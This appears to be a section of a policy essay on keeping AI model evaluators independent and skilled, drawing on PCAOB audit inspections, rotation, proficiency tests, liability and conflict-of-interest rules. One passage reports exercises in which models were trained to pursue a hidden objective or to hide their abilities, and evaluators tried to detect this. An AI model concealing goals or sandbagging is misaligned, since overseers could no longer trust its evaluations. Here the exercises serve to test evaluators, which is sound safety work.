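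Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, tested whether inspections of auditors by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) made investors trust company accounts more. A surprising profit should move a company's share price further if investors believe the figure. Because inspections started at different times for different auditors, the researchers could compare companies whose auditors had been inspected with companies whose auditors had not. Share prices responded almost 20 percent more to the same size of surprise after inspections began. Two of the three researchers had held positions at the PCAOB, though it didn't fund the study. The result is good evidence that inspections raised trust, but it doesn't directly show that the accounts became more accurate.

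Other studies looked at the audits themselves. Some foreign governments barred the American inspectors, and *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) compared auditors the inspectors could reach with those they couldn't. The two groups had looked alike before inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors within reach more often warned that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) found that after inspectors criticized auditors' work on clients' controls, the auditors gave more unfavorable opinions on those controls, that these opinions were warranted, and that audit fees rose.

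The companies may benefit too. *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* found that foreign companies raised extra outside capital worth 1.4 percent of their assets and increased investment by 0.5 percent of assets. The effects were larger in countries where no local regulator inspected auditors.

The board's recent record is harder to interpret. It calls an audit seriously deficient if the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, even if the accounts turn out to be correct. These are the rates for the four largest firms, from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* and, for 2025, Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*:

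| Inspection year | Inspected audits with serious deficiencies |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

George Kramer, a lawyer at the board for 12 years, asked in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) whether the auditors had improved or the inspectors had weakened. If earlier trends had continued, the 2025 rate would have been 14 to 17 percent. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28 percent to 5 percent in one year, and Kramer put the odds of such a fall by chance at 1 in 6,000. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. The new chair and the chair's chief of staff had both worked for Ernst & Young, and nobody has said publicly whether they stayed out of decisions about their old firm.

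Kramer suspects that someone removed findings from the draft reports but admits this is speculation, because the law keeps the process secret. The earlier figures should also be read with caution, because the largest firms' audits are unlikely to have become twice as bad between 2020 and 2022 and then improved by more than two-thirds by 2025. Some of the swing probably came from changes in which audits the inspectors chose or how strictly they judged them.

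Enforcement has also declined. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the board's disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 in 2025, and that its fines halved to about $17.6 million. But inspectors still found faults in 66 percent of the brokerage firm audits they examined that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

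An AI board designed like the PCAOB would also be vulnerable to the government. Companies must pay for the PCAOB by law, so they can't withhold its funding, but the government can. Kalkar and colleagues use the PCAOB as a model for their proposed fund and would also let an outside public body approve the budget. Fixed terms for board members and budgets set several years ahead would give some protection, but a legislature could still abolish the board. The US House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB in 2025, but the Senate removed the provision.

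### Rotation and the cost of starting again

Rotation guards against the leniency that can come from an auditor's friendship with a client or hope of keeping its business for decades. American law requires the lead partner on an audit to step aside after five years but lets the accounting firm stay. Raji and colleagues describe the evidence on such rules as mixed. One study found few benefits overall, but companies corrected more past accounts in the first two years after a new partner arrived, which suggests that a fresh look finds some mistakes.

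Italy went further and made listed companies change their whole audit firm after nine years. Mara Cameran and colleagues found that new auditors there spent about 17 percent more hours than usual in the first year. They also found some evidence that audits were worse in the first three years than later, presumably because the new firm was still learning the client's business.

Rotating evaluation organizations would lose a lot of knowledge in AI. METR's small team needed eleven weeks to study how fast one company's research was moving, and a replacement would have to learn the company's systems from the beginning. Rotating individual evaluators within the same organization, as American accounting firms do with partners, would preserve more knowledge. But there are only a few frontier companies, so an evaluator who finishes working on Anthropic may move to OpenAI knowing Anthropic's secrets.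 Rotation also does little about fees or access, and Gujarat's old three-year limit didn't make its auditors honest.

### Testing the evaluators

Even a completely independent evaluator can be bad at the job. To check an evaluator's skill, organizers can run a proficiency test, in which they give it a system whose faults they already know and count how many it finds. Kalkar and colleagues take the idea from forensic laboratories.

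Those laboratories' results show why good reputations aren't enough. In a 1995 test of 156 American fingerprint examiners, only 44 percent got every answer right, and 22 percent matched at least one print to the wrong person. In a larger study that Bradford Ulery and colleagues published in 2011, 169 examiners wrongly declared a match in only 0.1 percent of comparisons between prints from different people, but they missed 7.5 percent of true matches.

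The examiners in both cases knew they were taking a test. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control avoided this problem in a 1985 study of 13 drug-testing laboratories by disguising test samples as those of ordinary patients. The laboratories' error rates on samples containing barbiturates ranged from 11 to 94 percent. The researchers concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew were tests. Even so, only about a tenth of American public crime laboratories used blind tests in 2014. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose hiding some tests among AI evaluators' ordinary work where possible.

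AI researchers have already run similar exercises openly. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth had neither the model's internal parameters nor its training data, which may explain its failure better than a lack of skill. In another exercise that year, with the UK AI Security Institute, one team trained some models to hide their abilities, and a second team could not reliably identify them.

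These exercises are expensive because somebody has to build convincing faulty models and replace them as evaluators learn to recognize the old ones. A planted fault may also differ from one that develops by accident. But the exercises would let a new evaluator prove its skill without knowing anyone at an AI company, and they would measure accuracy more directly than any of the other proposals.

### Liability, registers and discipline

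Liability makes it more expensive for an evaluator to be wrong. In 1995, Congress made it harder for American shareholders to sue auditors. Marshall Geiger and Kannan Raghunandan found that auditors afterwards became less likely to warn about companies that were about to go bankrupt. Other things changed in the 1990s too, but the finding fits the idea that fear of lawsuits had made auditors more careful.

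The threat of liability is weaker when the harm far exceeds the evaluator's wealth. A nonprofit with $20 million can't pay a $90 million penalty, let alone compensate the victims of a catastrophe. Insurance would provide more money for victims but might make the evaluator less careful, unless insurers charged careless evaluators more. Heavy liability could also drive out small nonprofits and leave the work to large accounting firms.

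Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that several technology companies helped found, recommends in *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* that evaluators be required to carry professional insurance once insurers offer suitable policies. Its recommendations rely more on discipline by professional bodies. These bodies would publish their entry criteria, vet applicants, keep a public register and regularly reassess members' competence. They would also investigate complaints, protect whistleblowers, publish disciplinary decisions and remove members when warranted.

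One of its less obvious suggestions is that members' agreements with a professional body should let that body see client information. Otherwise, the body might receive a serious complaint about an evaluation and have no right to see the evidence. The British group drafting a voluntary code of ethics is also working on a registration process, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*.

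Registration alone is weak evidence that a firm does the work it is registered to do. caalley's *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (2026) reports that 863 of the 1,444 accounting firms registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), or 60 percent, performed none of the audits the board oversees.

Many of these ideas were already in *Outsider Oversight*, which recommended an audit oversight board, accreditation, training and a database of audit results. Raji and colleagues preferred accreditation by a professional body to government licensing, partly because several studies had found that changing the licensing requirements for American accountants had not meaningfully affected their quality. The evidence for training was better. Food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about how to apply the health code, and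 a randomized trial found that training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent.

### Letting more people look

Hiring several evaluators with different outlooks makes it less likely that they all miss the same problem. For years, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face recognition programs without measuring whether they worked equally well for different groups. Its testers could have measured this, but hadn't thought it important enough. The institute began measuring it after Gender Shades, an outside audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, and found that some programs were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

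Using more evaluators costs more and exposes more of a company's confidential information. A company might also commission four reports and publish only the most favorable one. Guaranteed publication would prevent this. Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, each evaluator would record its plan before testing, and every evaluation would end in a public statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limits. The company and the designation body would get the full report. An evaluator could also conclude that it had too little evidence, so a company couldn't pass by withholding information.

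The evidence that publishing results improves behavior is mixed. Raji and colleagues cite one study in which food businesses complied better when inspection results were public, and others that found no effect. Restaurant grades became inflated in some places, and grading took inspectors' time away from more serious hazards.

The PCAOB compromises by publishing faults in particular audits but keeping its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret for 12 months. It then publishes those criticisms only if the firm hasn't fixed the problem, according to its report on KPMG (PCAOB, 2026). This gives the firm a reason to act quickly. Twelve months would be a long delay in AI, where the leading companies release a new model about every two months.

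All these arrangements require somebody to invite or appoint the evaluator. Researchers can test public products without an invitation or the company's goodwill, but they may need legal help. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and the face recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups that had investigated it. Such work can be valuable, as when repeated outside audits showed that Facebook's job and housing advertisements still discriminated after the company had promised changes.

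Many speakers at a 2024 workshop described by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy wanted legal "safe harbors" for such researchers, which would protect them from lawsuits and account bans if they followed agreed rules. Software security has customs about whom to tell about a flaw and when, but Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that with AI he just wrote a paper and put it online. A safe harbor would need conditions, such as warning the company first, because a criminal could also claim to be doing research. It wouldn't help anyone examine an unreleased model.

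### When the experts have ties

A strict rule against ties to AI companies would exclude many of the people who know how to evaluate the companies' models. Suppose that 100 people can competently test a model for hidden aims, and that 60 of them recently worked at one of four frontier companies, 15 at each. Barring all 60 would leave 40 evaluators, while barring people only from judging their own former employer would leave 85 for each company. However, the milder rule would let a former OpenAI employee who still owns OpenAI shares judge Anthropic.

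A cooling-off period makes people wait a fixed time before moving between a company and an evaluator. If it applies to people arriving from a company, their knowledge goes out of date, since they might miss six new models in a year away. If it applies to evaluators who want to join a company, they can work at full strength until they leave, but some good candidates may never become evaluators because they want to keep their options open. The second kind is probably better, since it removes the reason to please a future employer without removing anyone who already has the skills.

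Recusal is more precise. Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from assessing any company in which they or a close relative own shares. A large organization can easily assign another evaluator, but a team of six may not have one. Outsiders also need to know that the recusal happened, and Kramer couldn't find out whether the former Ernst & Young staff had recused themselves.

Disclosing conflicts of interest is the easiest safeguard to adopt because it excludes nobody, but it can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped other people guess the value of coins in a jar. Advisers who earned more when the guess was too high suggested about $20 on average if their interest was secret, and about $24 if they had to disclose it. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to offset the increase. Disclosure is more useful when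 somebody other than the reader has to act on it, for instance by taking the conflicted evaluator off the evaluation.

Government-employed evaluators take no money from companies, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes something close to this. A presidential order of June 2026 lets the director of the National Security Agency both set a classified standard for dangerous hacking ability and decide which models meet it. The proposal would bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' fees. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, which would limit the cost of the extra step.

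But the centers depend on the Defense Department for their money, and might hesitate to report that a system the department favored was unsafe. Government agencies also have trouble matching AI companies' salaries, and new leaders can quickly change an inspector's budget and priorities, as happened at the PCAOB.

Evaluators could avoid part of the problem by separating advice from judgment, as the American heart associations do when they let experts with conflicts of interest discuss a guideline but not vote on it. A recent Anthropic employee could explain how the company trains its models and suggest where to look for problems, while people without such ties chose the tests and signed the conclusions. The adviser might still steer them away from a problem, deliberately or not, so they would need enough skill to notice. A proficiency test could check for that skill before they started.
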